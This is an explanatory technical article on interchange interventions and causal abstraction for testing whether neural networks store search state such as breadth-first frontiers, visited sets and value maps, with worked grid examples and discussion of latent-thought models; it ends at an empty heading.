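# Interchange interventions on search state: frontiers, visited sets and value maps

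## Search algorithms, their state, and interchange interventions

A search algorithm finds something, usually a route from a start to a goal, by going through the possible places in a systematic order. Everything the algorithm carries from one step to the next is its *search state*. Breadth-first search keeps track of the places it has already reached and the places to look at next. Value iteration keeps a number for every place on the map.

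Neural networks can learn to solve mazes and to find paths through graphs (sets of points, or nodes, with links between them) without anyone programming a search algorithm into them. Training may have produced one anyway, with something like a search state in the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. An *interchange intervention* is an experiment that tests this. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs, copies the supposed state from one run into the other, makes the same swap in the algorithm, and compares the results. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) set out the method in roughly its present form in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They used a language task with no search in it, but the method needs only a network and an algorithm to compare it with.

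### Why correct answers do not identify the algorithm

Take a grid of three rows and three columns with a wall in the middle, which leaves eight open cells:

```
A B C
D # E
F G H
```

Moves go one cell up, down, left or right, and the shortest route from A to H takes 4 of them. Suppose a network receives this grid, with A as the start and H as the goal, and outputs 4. It may have searched outward from A, worked backwards from H to give every cell its distance, or just added two rows down to two columns across, ignoring the wall. Testing the trip from B to G would expose that last method, which gives 2 when the shortest route takes 4. More tests of this kind can't distinguish the two searches, because both are correct and so return the same number on every grid.

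Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a smaller pair of this kind. Two circuits each take four bits and output 1 if the first two bits match and the last two match, or if neither pair does. The first circuit checks each pair separately and then compares the two findings. The second also checks the first pair, but it takes its output from a unit that looks at all four bits at once. The circuits agree on all 16 inputs. Now reach in and flip the finding about the first pair. The first circuit's output flips with it, while the second circuit's output stays put, because nothing downstream depends on that finding. So tampering with the inside separates what testing from the outside could not. (There is a catch, which the same paper works through: redefine the second circuit's variables in the right way and it turns into the first.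 What an intervention shows therefore depends on what one has agreed to count as a part.)

### Breadth-first search and value iteration

Breadth-first search spreads outward from the start in rings. Its *frontier* is the set of cells it reached most recently and will expand next. Its *visited set* contains every cell it has reached so far. At the outset both contain only the start, and each step then makes two updates:

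$$\text{frontier}_{t+1} = \text{neighbours}(\text{frontier}_t) \setminus \text{visited}_t$$

$$\text{visited}_{t+1} = \text{visited}_t \cup \text{frontier}_{t+1}$$

In words: collect all the neighbours of the frontier cells, throw out those already in the visited set, and what remains is the new frontier, which the visited set then absorbs. The subtraction matters. Without it the search from A would step to B and D and then straight back to A. On the small grid, three steps from A look like this:

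| Step | Frontier | Visited set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | A |
| 1 | B, D | A, B, D |
| 2 | C, F | A, B, C, D, F |
| 3 | E, G | A, B, C, D, E, F, G |

The fourth step adds the goal, H, to the frontier. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Breadth-First Search* describes the aim as computing "level sets", where level *i* holds everything at distance *i* from the start. The frontier after step *i* is exactly level *i*, so the algorithm can return the number of the step that adds the goal, here 4, as the length of the shortest route.

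Value iteration keeps a *value map*, an array with one number per cell. In the general version the number stands for the reward that an agent can expect to collect from that cell onward if it acts well. The update for a cell *s* is

$$v_{k+1}(s) = \max_a \big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma\, v_k(s_a) \,\big]$$

where *a* ranges over the possible moves, *r(s,a)* is the immediate reward for the move, and *s_a* is the cell where the move leads. (If moves have random outcomes, an average over the outcomes replaces the single next cell.) The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that lie further off: each extra move of delay multiplies a reward by γ. One update of every cell, with all the new numbers computed from the old map, is a *sweep*.

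Suppose that stepping onto H earns a reward of 1 and ends the trip, nothing else earns a reward, and γ is 0.9. If all values start at 0, the first sweep sets E and G to 1, the second sets C and F to 0.9, the third sets B and D to 0.81, and the fourth sets A to 0.729. An agent that always picks the best-scoring move then takes a shortest route to H.

For plain path-finding there is a simpler form. Charge a cost of 1 per move in place of the reward, drop the discount, and minimise the cost:

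$$\text{dist}_{k+1}(s) = 1 + \min_{s' \in \text{neighbours}(s)} \text{dist}_k(s'), \qquad \text{dist}(\text{goal}) = 0$$

Each cell takes one plus the smallest distance among its neighbours, and the goal stays at 0 throughout. With ∞ for "no route known yet", three sweeps towards H give:

| Sweep | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | 0 |
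| 1 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | 1 | ∞ | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | ∞ | ∞ | 2 | ∞ | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | ∞ | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If breadth-first search starts from H instead of A, its frontier at step *k* is the set of cells whose distance becomes finite at sweep *k* of value iteration. The two algorithms keep different records and use them differently. Value iteration recomputes every cell at every sweep, whereas breadth-first search never removes a cell from its visited set. This difference does not affect the answer in an undisturbed run.

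### Causal models and the interchange intervention

Comparing a network with an algorithm requires a description that fits both, usually a *causal model*. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, define a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism that computes its value from the values of the others. Both programs and neural networks fit this description, with each neuron in a network treated as a variable. To *intervene* on a causal model is to replace a variable's mechanism with a constant and recompute everything downstream.

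The easiest illustration, from a Stanford AI Lab post, is a hypothetical network with one hidden layer of three neurons that adds three numbers perfectly. One hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers to get a partial sum S, holds the third number separately, and then adds the two. As a causal model, this procedure gives S = 4 and an output of 9 on the input [1, 3, 5], and S = 9 and an output of 15 on [4, 5, 6].

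The *base input*, whose run we change, is [1, 3, 5], and the *source input*, which supplies the new value, is [4, 5, 6]. We set S in the base run to 9, its value in the source run. The third number is still 5, so the algorithm outputs 9 + 5 = 14.

We then do the same with the network. If the hypothesis places S in the third hidden neuron, we run the network on [4, 5, 6] and record that neuron's activation. We then run it on [1, 3, 5], replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one, and recompute the output. An output of 14 is some evidence for the hypothesis, and it is informative because 14 is the correct answer to neither input. An output of 9 would suggest that the neuron does not affect the output, and an output of 15 would suggest that it carries the third number along with the other two.

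The claim that the third neuron holds S is an *alignment*. In the full definition from Geiger and colleagues' 2025 paper, an alignment sorts the network's neurons into one group for each variable of the algorithm and one group for neurons that match no variable. It also supplies a translation from the activations of each variable's group into values of that variable. The experimenter does not have to work out the translation, because whatever activations the group has on [4, 5, 6] count as "S = 9", the value of S on that input. If the group has identical activations on two inputs for which S differs, no consistent translation exists and the alignment is false.

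One successful intervention proves little. In the 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues require the network and the algorithm to agree for every pair of base and source inputs. With digits from 0 to 9, that means 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs, and the third number needs a separate test. Checking every case is feasible for toy networks. The 2025 paper includes a hand-built network with 81 possible inputs that passes every case, including the 81³ (531,441) interventions that set two variables at once from two different sources.

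Trained networks rarely pass every case, so researchers report a share. *Interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA, is the fraction of interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. For a set *P* of pairs of base *b* and source *s*:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{(b,s) \in P} \mathbf{1}\big[\, N_{L \leftarrow s}(b) = A_{X \leftarrow s}(b) \,\big]$$

Here *N* is the network, *A* the algorithm, *X* the variable under test, and *L* the part of the network aligned with it. The subscript *L ← s* sets *L* to the activation it has on the source input, and *X ← s* sets *X* to its value on that input. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. If every base is its own source, the interventions change nothing and the formula gives the network's ordinary accuracy, measured against the algorithm. IIA can be a much stricter test than ordinary accuracy,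 depending on the pairs used. The Stanford AI Lab post cites 2022 work in which networks with perfect ordinary accuracy had imperfect IIA because they had found solutions that worked on the test inputs without following the algorithm internally.

### Reading a value and changing it

An easier way to look for a variable is to train a *probe*, a small model that reads the variable off the activations. If a probe recovers the partial sum from some neuron, the information is there, but the network may not use it. Geiger and colleagues give a network of their own that contains such information but does not use it at all.

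The network adds three numbers, again with three hidden neurons. The first adds the first two inputs, the second adds all three, and the third copies the last input. The output depends only on the second neuron. On [1, 3, 5] the hidden neurons hold 4, 9 and 5, and the output is 9. A probe on the first neuron reads the partial sum perfectly on every input. But if we overwrite that neuron with the 9 from [4, 5, 6], the output remains 9, whereas the two-stage algorithm would give 14. The network therefore does not add in two stages, although someone relying on the probe would conclude that it does.

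That network is artificial, but the same paper compares probes with interchange interventions on a trained one, a version of the language model BERT that predicts whether one sentence follows from another. The hypothesised algorithm first computes the relation between matching phrases (say, the two sentences' object nouns with their adjectives), then combines the results. Probes detected the relation between the object phrases in nearly all the locations examined, but interchange interventions identified only a few where it affected the answer as the algorithm requires. For most of the algorithm's variables, the network matched the algorithm on a sizeable subset of 1,000 sampled examples, but not all. The subsets were much smaller for an older type of network, which had scored 46% on the task against BERT's 88%.

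Probes can still suggest where to intervene, but even a powerful probe cannot establish a causal role. *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* (Geiger, Potts and Icard, 2023) cites several independent groups on this point.

Interventions other than interchanges include *ablation*, which overwrites part of the network with zeros or an average, adding noise, and *steering*, which adds a vector the experimenter has chosen to push the output in some direction. All of these can show that a part matters, but they are weak evidence about what the part holds, because an algorithm usually has no counterpart to "the frontier plus noise" and so yields no prediction to check. In an interchange, the new value comes from a real run on another input, and the algorithm has a value for that input too. Researchers also call the network half of the procedure *activation patching* or *resampling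 ablation*, but some experiments under those names never run the algorithm alongside, so they have no exact prediction for the patched network to match.

### How the method developed

Atticus Geiger, Kyle Richardson and Christopher Potts used interchange interventions in 2020 to look for word-level logical relations in a BERT model. The 2021 paper tied the technique to Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern's version of causal abstraction, an existing theory of when a simple causal model faithfully summarizes a complicated one. Work in 2022 added IIA and a way to train networks to pass the test. Geiger and colleagues noted in the 2023 preprint that the theory had so far covered only algorithms with a single intermediate variable, and they extended it to several variables, each with its own source. The 2025 journal paper, a much-revised version of that preprint, extends the theory to variables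 spread across overlapping sets of neurons, for which researchers can learn the alignment instead of guessing it. It also treats ablation, steering and activation patching within the same framework.

### When the variable is a set or an array

Unlike the partial sum, which is one number, a frontier is a set and a value map is an array, so each has parts. In the 2025 paper's bubble-sort example, Geiger and colleagues give the algorithm a separate variable for every position in the list on every pass. For a search frontier, that would mean a yes-or-no variable for each cell at each step. The theory also allows these to be merged into a single variable for the whole frontier. An experimenter can therefore replace the whole set or map at once (a *whole-array patch*) or only the entry for one cell (a *cell-level patch*).

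The parts of the search state cannot vary independently. The small grid's eight open cells have 256 possible subsets, but with the wall in its current position, searches from any start produce only 20 of them as non-empty frontiers, namely the eight single cells and twelve of the pairs. A cell-level patch can easily create one of the other subsets. The update rule still determines what should happen next, but the network may never have been in such a state, so a failure is harder to interpret than in the addition example. Similar constraints apply between the frontier and the visited set. In an ordinary run, every frontier cell is also in the visited set, and patching only the frontier can break that.

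If the base run searches from A and the source run from B, both with H as the goal, then after two steps the base frontier is C and F, and the source frontier is D and E. We then copy the source frontier into the base run but leave the base visited set unchanged. The neighbours of D and E are A, C, F and H, and the base run has already visited all of them except H. The next frontier should therefore contain only H, instead of E and G as it would without the patch, and the answer should drop from 4 to 3. If the copied activations also carried the source's visited set, the next frontier would be F and H, but the answer would still be 3. We therefore can't tell from the answer whether the visited set was copied too, but we can tell from the state of cell F one step after the patch.

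## One variable for the whole array, or one for each cell

An experimenter can treat a frontier as one set-valued variable or as one yes-or-no variable per cell. This choice determines which patches the experimenter can make, and how many.

On a grid of 7 by 7 cells, the fine version has 49 variables per step for the frontier alone. The coarse version has one variable with 2⁴⁹ possible values, about 5.6 × 10¹⁴. As on the small grid, hardly any of those sets arise. If the grid has no walls, a search needs between 6 and 12 steps to reach the last cell, depending on where it starts, and counting every step from all 49 starts gives at most 511 different non-empty frontiers. Walls add more, but a whole-array patch can still install only a frontier that some real input produces. Cell-level patches could assemble any of the 2⁴⁹ sets, because every cell is on the frontier in some runs and off it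 in others, and we can take each cell's entry from a suitable source.

Even with one base and one source, there are 2⁴⁹ ways to choose which cells to copy. Testing them all at a million patched runs per second would take about 18 years, so researchers have to sample. Geiger and colleagues formally define IIA as an average over a probability distribution on interventions, which allows for sampling, but the score then depends on the distribution.

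A possible middle option is one variable for each corridor. In a dead-end corridor of six cells, with the start outside it, the search enters from the open end, so the visited cells always form an unbroken run from the entrance. Only 7 of the 64 states are therefore possible, and a single variable for how far the search has got covers them all. But corridors depend on the walls, so an experimenter would have to redefine the variables for every maze, while per-cell variables could stay the same.

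### Turning a fine model into a coarse one

Geiger and colleagues show that three operations are enough to get from a network's neurons to the variables of any algorithm aligned with it:

- *Marginalisation* removes variables and connects their parents directly to their children. If we remove the whole search state at every odd-numbered step, each remaining update adds two rings of cells at once.
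- *Variable merge* replaces a group of variables with one variable, whose value lists all of theirs. It turns 49 yes-or-no variables into one frontier.
- *Value merge* pools several values of a variable into one, for instance all activations above some threshold into "yes".

One of their examples is a small network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers. Its three hidden neurons compute the first number minus the second, the second minus the first, and the sum, with negative results set to zero. The output is half their total. For inputs 7 and 4, the neurons hold 3, 0 and 11, and the output is 7. If we marginalise the third neuron, merge the other two into a pair, and pool the pair's values according to which number is larger, we get a model with one yes-or-no variable, "the first number is at least as large as the second", which selects the output.

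A value merge is safe only if the merged values have the same effects. For example, a model that records only the frontier's size can't predict the result of the earlier patch from C and F to D and E, which lowered the answer from 4 to 3 without changing the size. Some distinctions can be dropped, however. Many programs keep the frontier as a queue, in which C before F differs from F before C. The order doesn't affect the distances, so treating the frontier as a set is already a safe value merge.

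Marginalisation, which means deleting a variable, can also be restricted. Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, work with models that may involve chance, and they allow a variable to be deleted only if it does not feed two different variables. In breadth-first search each new frontier feeds both the visited set and the next frontier, so their rule forbids deleting it alone. If we first merge the frontier and visited set of each step into one state, and the algorithm gives its answer only at the end, each state feeds only the next one and we can delete it. Geiger and colleagues have no such restriction, because in their deterministic models the deleted variable's children can recompute what they need from its parents.

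### Bubble sort, an array that changes over time

Bubble sort sorts a list by passing through it repeatedly and swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. Besides the variables for list positions, the model that Geiger and colleagues built has one for each comparison and one for each value being carried along the list. They first marginalise the comparisons and the carried values, which leaves only the list after each pass. On the list 3, 2, 1 it looks like this:

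| Pass | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

They then merge down the columns. Position 1, for example, becomes a single variable whose value is its whole history after the input (2, 1, 1 and so on). A value merge then replaces each history with the number it settles on. The resulting model takes an unsorted list and returns a sorted one.

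That is a correct abstraction of bubble sort, but also of every other sorting algorithm. Merging over time has removed everything that a patch halfway through could test. The merged variables also depend on each other cyclically, because the histories must fit together, while interchange interventions as Geiger and colleagues define them require an acyclic model. Similarly, if we merged each cell's entry in a value map across all sweeps, we would get the final distances, which any correct path-finder can produce. To test search, we have to merge all the cells at each step and keep the steps separate.

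### What success at one grain implies at another

A *joint patch* replaces the entries of several cells at once. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) defines it for any collection of non-overlapping groups of variables, each with its own source input.

If the network agrees with the algorithm on every joint patch, it also agrees on every whole-array patch, because copying the whole array is the joint patch that includes all the cells and takes them all from the same source. This assumes that the activations for the whole array are exactly those for the individual cells. High average agreement on joint patches is not enough for this inference, because the full set of 49 cells is one of 2⁴⁹ subsets, and a random sample of subsets will almost never contain it.

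The reverse inference fails, as an example with two cells shows. In the small grid from earlier, H has two neighbours, E and G. Suppose a network outputs whether either of them is on the frontier after three steps. Starting from A, both are; from B, neither is; from F, only E is; and from C, only G is. The entries for E and G, *e* and *g*, are 1 if the cell is on the frontier and 0 if it is not.

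Suppose the network stores the entries in two neurons as

$$u = e + g, \qquad v = e - g$$

and answers yes when *u* is at least 1. Copying both neurons transfers the source frontier exactly, so the network passes all 16 whole-array patches. Now suppose the experimenter aligns *u* with E and *v* with G. With A as the base and B as the source, patching E alone should leave G on the frontier and the answer at yes. But *u* drops from 2 to 0, and the network answers no. Each cell passes only 12 of its 16 tests, and swapping the alignment doesn't help.

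The cells are *entangled*, meaning that neither has a neuron to itself. This is easy to fix here because (*u* + *v*)/2 recovers *e* and (*u* − *v*)/2 recovers *g*. If we convert to those coordinates, patch there and convert back, both cells pass. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which learns a suitable rotation of the activations. Trained networks can need such a rotation too. Geiger and colleagues report a network trained on the same pair-matching task as their two circuits, with objects in place of bits. No grouping of its neurons fitted the algorithm that checks each pair separately, but rotating one hidden layer made the algorithm fit.

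A rotation can separate the cells only if the vector has enough dimensions. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the rotated vector as a set of perpendicular subspaces, one for each variable and one for activity that does not affect behaviour. Forty-nine cells therefore need at least 49 dimensions, and a separate visited set needs another 49. Englberger and Dhami describe three concepts stored as directions in a plane, where they cannot all be perpendicular. If the directions are 120 degrees apart, adding one unit along the first lowers the reading along each of the others by one half, so no cell stored this way can be patched alone.

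In an extreme case, a single neuron holds *e* + 2*g*, one of the numbers 0 to 3. No rotation can split that number into two cells, but we can still separate them in principle by changing one binary digit and leaving the other. Geiger and colleagues show that setting single digits of a number obeys the same rules as setting separate variables. So when a whole-array patch succeeds and cell-level patches fail, the network may lack separate cells, or the experimenter may have looked for them in the wrong coordinates.

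Success on single cells does not guarantee joint patches either. Consider a different network for the same question, with one neuron holding *e*, another holding *g*, and a third holding *t* = *e* + *g*, computed directly from the input and aligned with nothing. It answers yes if

$$2(e + g) + t \ge 2$$

All four ordinary runs give the right answer, and so do all 32 single-cell patches, 16 for each cell. When A is the base, B is the source and both cells are patched, the algorithm answers no, because neither E nor G is on the frontier any longer. But the network still answers yes, because *t* keeps its value of 2 from the original run. The third neuron is a weak backup copy that decides the answer only when both cells have gone from on to off. Fifteen of the 16 whole-array patches succeed, for an IIA of 0.94, and someone could easily attribute the one failure to noise.

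This matters because much of the literature tests one variable at a time. In their 2021 experiments on sentence pairs, Geiger and colleagues used a separate causal model and a separate search for each variable. In a small example with two intermediate variables, *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) counts the causal model as an abstraction of the network if each variable passes on all 16 ordered pairs of inputs. The network with the backup neuron would meet that standard. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, describes interchange on single variables and adds that the idea extends naturally to several. The definition does extend, but interchanges on several variables at once need their own tests.

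Whole-array tests can be too easy to pass. If the patch copies every activation that the rest of the run depends on, the network will finish exactly as the source run would, whether or not it is searching. If we also replace the algorithm's entire state, the algorithm gives the source's answer too, so the two agree as long as the network was right about the source.

*Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports a similar problem in the language model GPT-2, on a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right one of two names. A coarse variable covering the whole circuit scored so close to the maximum that the paper kept it only as a control. A variable close to the output did little better at telling three versions of the model apart, with IIAs of 0.995, 0.985 and 0.995. A variable one stage earlier did separate them, scoring 0.930 on the version trained to concentrate the task in fewer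 components, 0.735 on a comparison version with matched accuracy, and 0.645 on the unmodified model. This task involves no search, but a high score for "the whole state" of a search probably needs a finer test beside it too.

### One map where the hypothesis names two sets

So far the grain has concerned a single array. Breadth-first search has two, the frontier and the visited set, and a network could get by with one. Let it store each cell's distance from the start, with ∞ for cells that the search has not reached. After step *k*,

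$$\text{visited}_k = \{s : d_k(s) \le k\}, \qquad \text{frontier}_k = \{s : d_k(s) = k\}$$

After two steps of the search from A, the map has 0 at A, 1 at B and D, 2 at C and F, and ∞ elsewhere. The five cells with a value of at most 2 are the visited set, and C and F are the frontier.

The derivation doesn't work in reverse. Take a T-shaped maze:

```
P Q R
# S #
# T #
```

Three steps into a search from either P or R, the frontier is T and the visited set is all five cells. But the map has P at 0 and R at 2 when the search starts from P, and the reverse when it starts from R. The map therefore contains more information than the two sets, and we can get each set from it by a value merge.

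Probes for the frontier and the visited set would both succeed on a network with such a map, and an experimenter might conclude that the network stores two sets. An alignment rules this out because it requires a separate group of neurons for each variable, and here both sets would need the same neurons. Not every method has this requirement. *PLOT* (2026), which locates variables in networks, gives each variable a "handle" that specifies which activations to modify and how, but does not fully translate activations into values. If we test these handles one at a time, those for the frontier and the visited set could turn out to be two ways of writing to the same array.

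A better hypothesis for this network gives each cell one variable with three values: unvisited, on the frontier, and visited earlier. Separate frontier and visited variables would also allow a cell to be on the frontier but unvisited, which never happens in an ordinary run and which a distance map cannot represent.

An experimenter can tell the two designs apart by trying to put a cell on the frontier without marking it as visited. The experimenter runs the search from A for two steps, when E is still unvisited, and copies in only E's frontier entry from the search that starts at B, where E is on the frontier. If the network keeps two separate sets, E is then on the frontier but not in the visited set. C is also on the frontier and next to E, so the search adds E a second time, and the next frontier is E, G and H. If the network keeps one map, the patch writes a 2 at E, which also marks it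 as visited, and the next frontier is only G and H. The search reaches H at step 3 either way, so the experimenter has to check E itself.

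## Finding where a network stores each part of the search state

To check cell E after a patch, an experimenter has to know where the network stores E's entry. The architecture narrows this down. Some networks have a separate vector for every cell or node, so the obvious place to look for E's entry is E's own vector. Others pass the whole search through a single vector.

### One vector per cell

A convolutional recurrent network keeps one activation vector for each cell of the grid, and the numbers in each vector are called *channels*. At every tick, the network recomputes each cell's vector from the previous vectors of that cell and its neighbours, using the same weights for every cell. Breadth-first search follows the same pattern, since whether a cell joins the frontier depends only on the search state of that cell and its neighbours.

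Suppose channel 5 is high at frontier cells and low elsewhere. A cell-level patch copies channel 5 at one position from the source run, and a whole-array patch copies it at every position. On a 7 by 7 grid with 32 channels, the state is 1,568 numbers. The cell-level patch replaces one of them and the whole-array patch replaces 49. (Networks trained on the puzzle game Sokoban, which come later, hold parts of a plan in channels of this kind.)

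The ticks need not match the steps of the search. A network may take two ticks to add one ring of cells, or add two rings in one tick if each cell receives input from two cells away, so the experimenter has to line up the two runs by search step. Neighbouring cells may also hold copies of a cell's state. If D has a channel for whether A, the cell above it, is on the frontier, patching A alone leaves D with the old value. LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, carry two arrays from tick to tick, so if the experimenter patches only one, the other may undo the change.

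### One vector per node token

A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, splits its input into tokens and keeps a vector for each token at every layer. *Attention* lets a token collect information from other tokens, with weights that depend on how well their vectors match its own. If the input has a token for each graph node, the network can record a node's membership in a set in the vector at that node's token. A patch for E then replaces part of the vector at E's token after a chosen layer, and layers take the place of ticks.

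Edge lists complicate this because they name each cell more than once. The small grid with the wall in the middle has eight links, or 16 edges if each direction counts separately, so a prompt that lists all 16 names every cell four times. In a typical language model, a token can use only the tokens before it, so an early mention of E can't hold a result that depends on edges listed later. The experimenter has to find out which mention the network uses, or patch all four. If the source prompt lists the edges in a different order, the patch must still copy from E in the source prompt to E in the target prompt, even if their positions differ.

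### One vector for a whole set

Some language models can reason without writing words. At each step, the model feeds its last output vector, called a *latent thought*, back to itself as the next input instead of choosing a word. A 2024 training method called Coconut teaches models to do this. In *Reasoning by Superposition*, Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) asked how one such vector could represent a search. Their task gives the model the edges of a directed graph, a root node and two candidate nodes, and the model has to identify the one candidate that is reachable from the root.

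They first constructed a two-layer transformer by hand. Every node *v* has an embedding **u**ᵥ, the vector that stands for it in the input, and they assume that these embeddings are *orthonormal*: each has length 1 and all are perpendicular. After *c* steps the latent thought is

$$\mathbf{t}_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}} \sum_{v \in V_c} \mathbf{u}_v$$

where $V_c$ is the set of nodes reachable from the root within *c* steps. The factor in front keeps the vector at length 1. Although the paper speaks of superposed frontiers, $V_c$ is the visited set in the terms used here, because it includes every node reached earlier.

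Each edge is three tokens in the prompt (source node, target node and an edge marker), and attention in the first layer copies the two nodes into separate parts of the marker's vector. In the second layer, the current thought attends to the edge markers. The thought's inner product with an edge's source node is positive if the thought contains that node and zero otherwise, so the thought attends mostly to edges that leave visited nodes and adds their targets to itself. A final stage removes nodes with very small weights and gives the rest equal weight.

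In the T-shaped maze from earlier, P, Q and R form the top row, S is below Q, and T is below S. After two steps from P, the visited set is P, Q, R and S, each with weight 0.5. Seven directed edges leave these nodes. Three lead to Q, and one leads to each of P, R, S and T. If attention divides evenly among the edges, Q's weight rises to 0.93, the weights of P, R and S rise to 0.64, and T gets a weight of 0.14. The final stage then sets all five weights to 1/√5, or 0.447, which is the correct state for step 3.

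To answer, the model picks whichever of the two candidates has the larger weight in the thought. Zhu and colleagues prove that one set of parameters works for every directed graph up to a fixed size, provided that the number of thoughts exceeds the graph's diameter (the longest distance between two nodes). The best known result for constant-depth transformers that reason in words requires on the order of n² steps, where n is the number of nodes.

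### What the trained model learned

A construction shows only that such a network can exist, so Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer model from scratch, with 768 numbers per vector and eight attention heads, on questions that take three or four steps to solve. In stage *i* of training, the model produced *i* latent thoughts and then had to name the *i*-th node on a given correct route. It reached near-perfect accuracy, while a two-layer model that wrote out its steps solved about 75% of the questions and a 12-layer one solved 83%. Guessing would give 50%.

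The first layer behaved as constructed, with edge markers attending almost entirely to their own source and target nodes. For the second layer, Zhu and colleagues added up the attention that each edge received across all heads, and averaged it within groups of edges:

| Edges that leave | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a node not yet reached | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
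| any reached node | 2.12 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| a frontier node | 2.12 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| a frontier node, along the correct route | 2.54 | 1.72 | 1.67 | 2.23 |

Reached nodes get more attention than unreached ones throughout, as the construction requires. Unlike the construction, though, the trained model doesn't expand all visited nodes equally. By step 4, edges from reached nodes average 0.29. This group includes the frontier edges, which average 0.61, so edges from older nodes must average less than 0.29, not far above those from unreached nodes. Attention also varies widely within each group, with a standard deviation of 0.66 for the reached nodes.

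The thoughts show the same bias. Zhu and colleagues took the inner product of each thought with every node embedding. Reachable nodes scored clearly higher than unreachable ones, frontier nodes scored higher than other reachable nodes, and nodes on the correct route scored higher still. This could be because the model was trained to name a node on the correct route at every stage, so they trained another model to name a random frontier node instead. It also performed almost perfectly, and its thoughts followed a similar pattern. They leave the reason for future work.

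If the weights are graded like this, one vector could serve as both sets, with any clearly positive weight meaning "visited" and a high weight meaning "frontier". That would be the single map of the previous section in another form, and a patch could not change the two sets as separate variables. But Zhu and colleagues only measured inner products and attention scores. They did not overwrite a node's weight and check what the model did next (causal tests of latent thoughts come later).

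Gu and Fu (2026), in *Emergence of Frontier Superposition*, tested whether training finds the equal-weight sum. They counted a vector as a superposition, even with unequal weights, if it was not concentrated on one node, every reachable node contributed positively, and unreachable nodes contributed almost nothing. On random graphs with a search depth of three, they measured the cosine between the final state and the equal-weight sum, where 1 means the same direction. Training on the final state alone gave 0.37, and training on every step gave 0.69, close to their theoretical predictions of 0.35 and 0.71. They attribute this to the training signal from the last step fading as it travels back through the earlier ones.

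Even a cosine of 0.69 doesn't show which nodes are in the vector. In the T-shaped maze after two steps from P, the frontier is R and S. An equal-weight sum of only those two nodes has a cosine of √(2/4), or 0.71, with the equal-weight sum of all four visited nodes. The experimenter therefore needs the weight of each node separately.

### Both sets in one multiplexed token

*MUX* (Suleymanzade, Gozeten and colleagues, 2026) trains latent thoughts on an explicit target called a multiplexed token, which is a weighted average of the words or symbols that the model would otherwise have written at that step. If that step would have listed the frontier, a target with equal weights is a uniform distribution over the frontier nodes.

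This target omits the visited set, which breadth-first search needs for its subtraction. But Suleymanzade and colleagues prove that there is a sequence of vectors, each computed from the previous one and the graph, from which one can recover both the frontier and the visited set at every step. Whenever the frontier is not empty, applying the usual readout to these vectors also gives the target distribution to any desired precision.

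A vector can store both the frontier and the visited set even when its readout shows only the frontier. Suppose the vector holds 10 for frontier nodes, 0 for nodes visited earlier and −10 for unvisited ones. Two steps from P in the T-shaped maze, the entries are 10 for R and S, 0 for P and Q, and −10 for T. The readout is a softmax, which exponentiates every entry and rescales the results to add up to 1. It gives R and S 0.49998 each and the other nodes almost nothing, so anyone who looks only at the readout misses the visited set. Copying the whole vector into another run would transfer both the frontier and the visited set.

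The proof is an existence result, and the accompanying experiments measure accuracy. In one task, the model must choose signs for a list of integers to make the smallest non-negative total. In the other, it must decide whether five cards can make 24 when combined from left to right. With one latent thought per level of the search, the trained models scored 99.6% and 88.7%, against 98.9% and 85.0% for the best rival method. Accuracy cannot identify an algorithm, although Suleymanzade and colleagues take these results as direct verification of parallel search. The tasks also hardly involve the visited set. In both, each node belongs to one level and edges lead only to the next, so the search never meets a node it has already visited, and subtracting the visited set never removes anything.

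### Editing one node of a sum

A cell-level patch is harder when all the nodes share one vector. For example, suppose the base is the T-shaped maze after two steps from P, with weights of 0.5 on P, Q, R and S. The source is the same maze with a wall at R, so after two steps from P the visited set is P, Q and S, each with a weight of 1/√3, or about 0.577.

To remove R from the base set, we copy its weight from the source, which is 0. The base vector now has 0.5 on P, Q and S, and its length has dropped from 1 to 0.866. No ordinary run of the construction produces a vector of that length. If we or the network's own normalisation restore the length by dividing by 0.866, the three remaining weights rise from 0.5 to 0.577. These are the correct weights for three nodes, but an edit to one node has changed the weights of all the others. If the vector is not rescaled, a later failure could be caused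 by the wrong length rather than by R's absence.

Adding a node is worse, because the copied weight depends on the size of the source's set. Suppose the base is the three-node state and the source is a search that starts at R, which is walled in on all sides, so R is the only visited node and has weight 1. Copying that weight and rescaling gives 0.707 on R and 0.408 on each of the other three nodes, when all four should have 0.5. Attention can amplify the difference. If a layer multiplies inner products by 10 before the softmax, each edge leaving R gets about 20 times as much attention as each edge leaving the other nodes. A safer edit gives R the same weight as the other members and then rescales the whole vector. The experimenter can also patch in a four-node state from a real run to check that the model accepts states of that size.

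In Zhu and colleagues' construction, the next step makes the weights equal again, which would remove small errors of this kind. An experimenter can't count on this in their trained model, which has unequal weights in ordinary runs. Earlier thoughts also remain in the model's input, so after a patch to the latest thought, a trained model may still read the old set from an earlier one.

### Distributed alignment search

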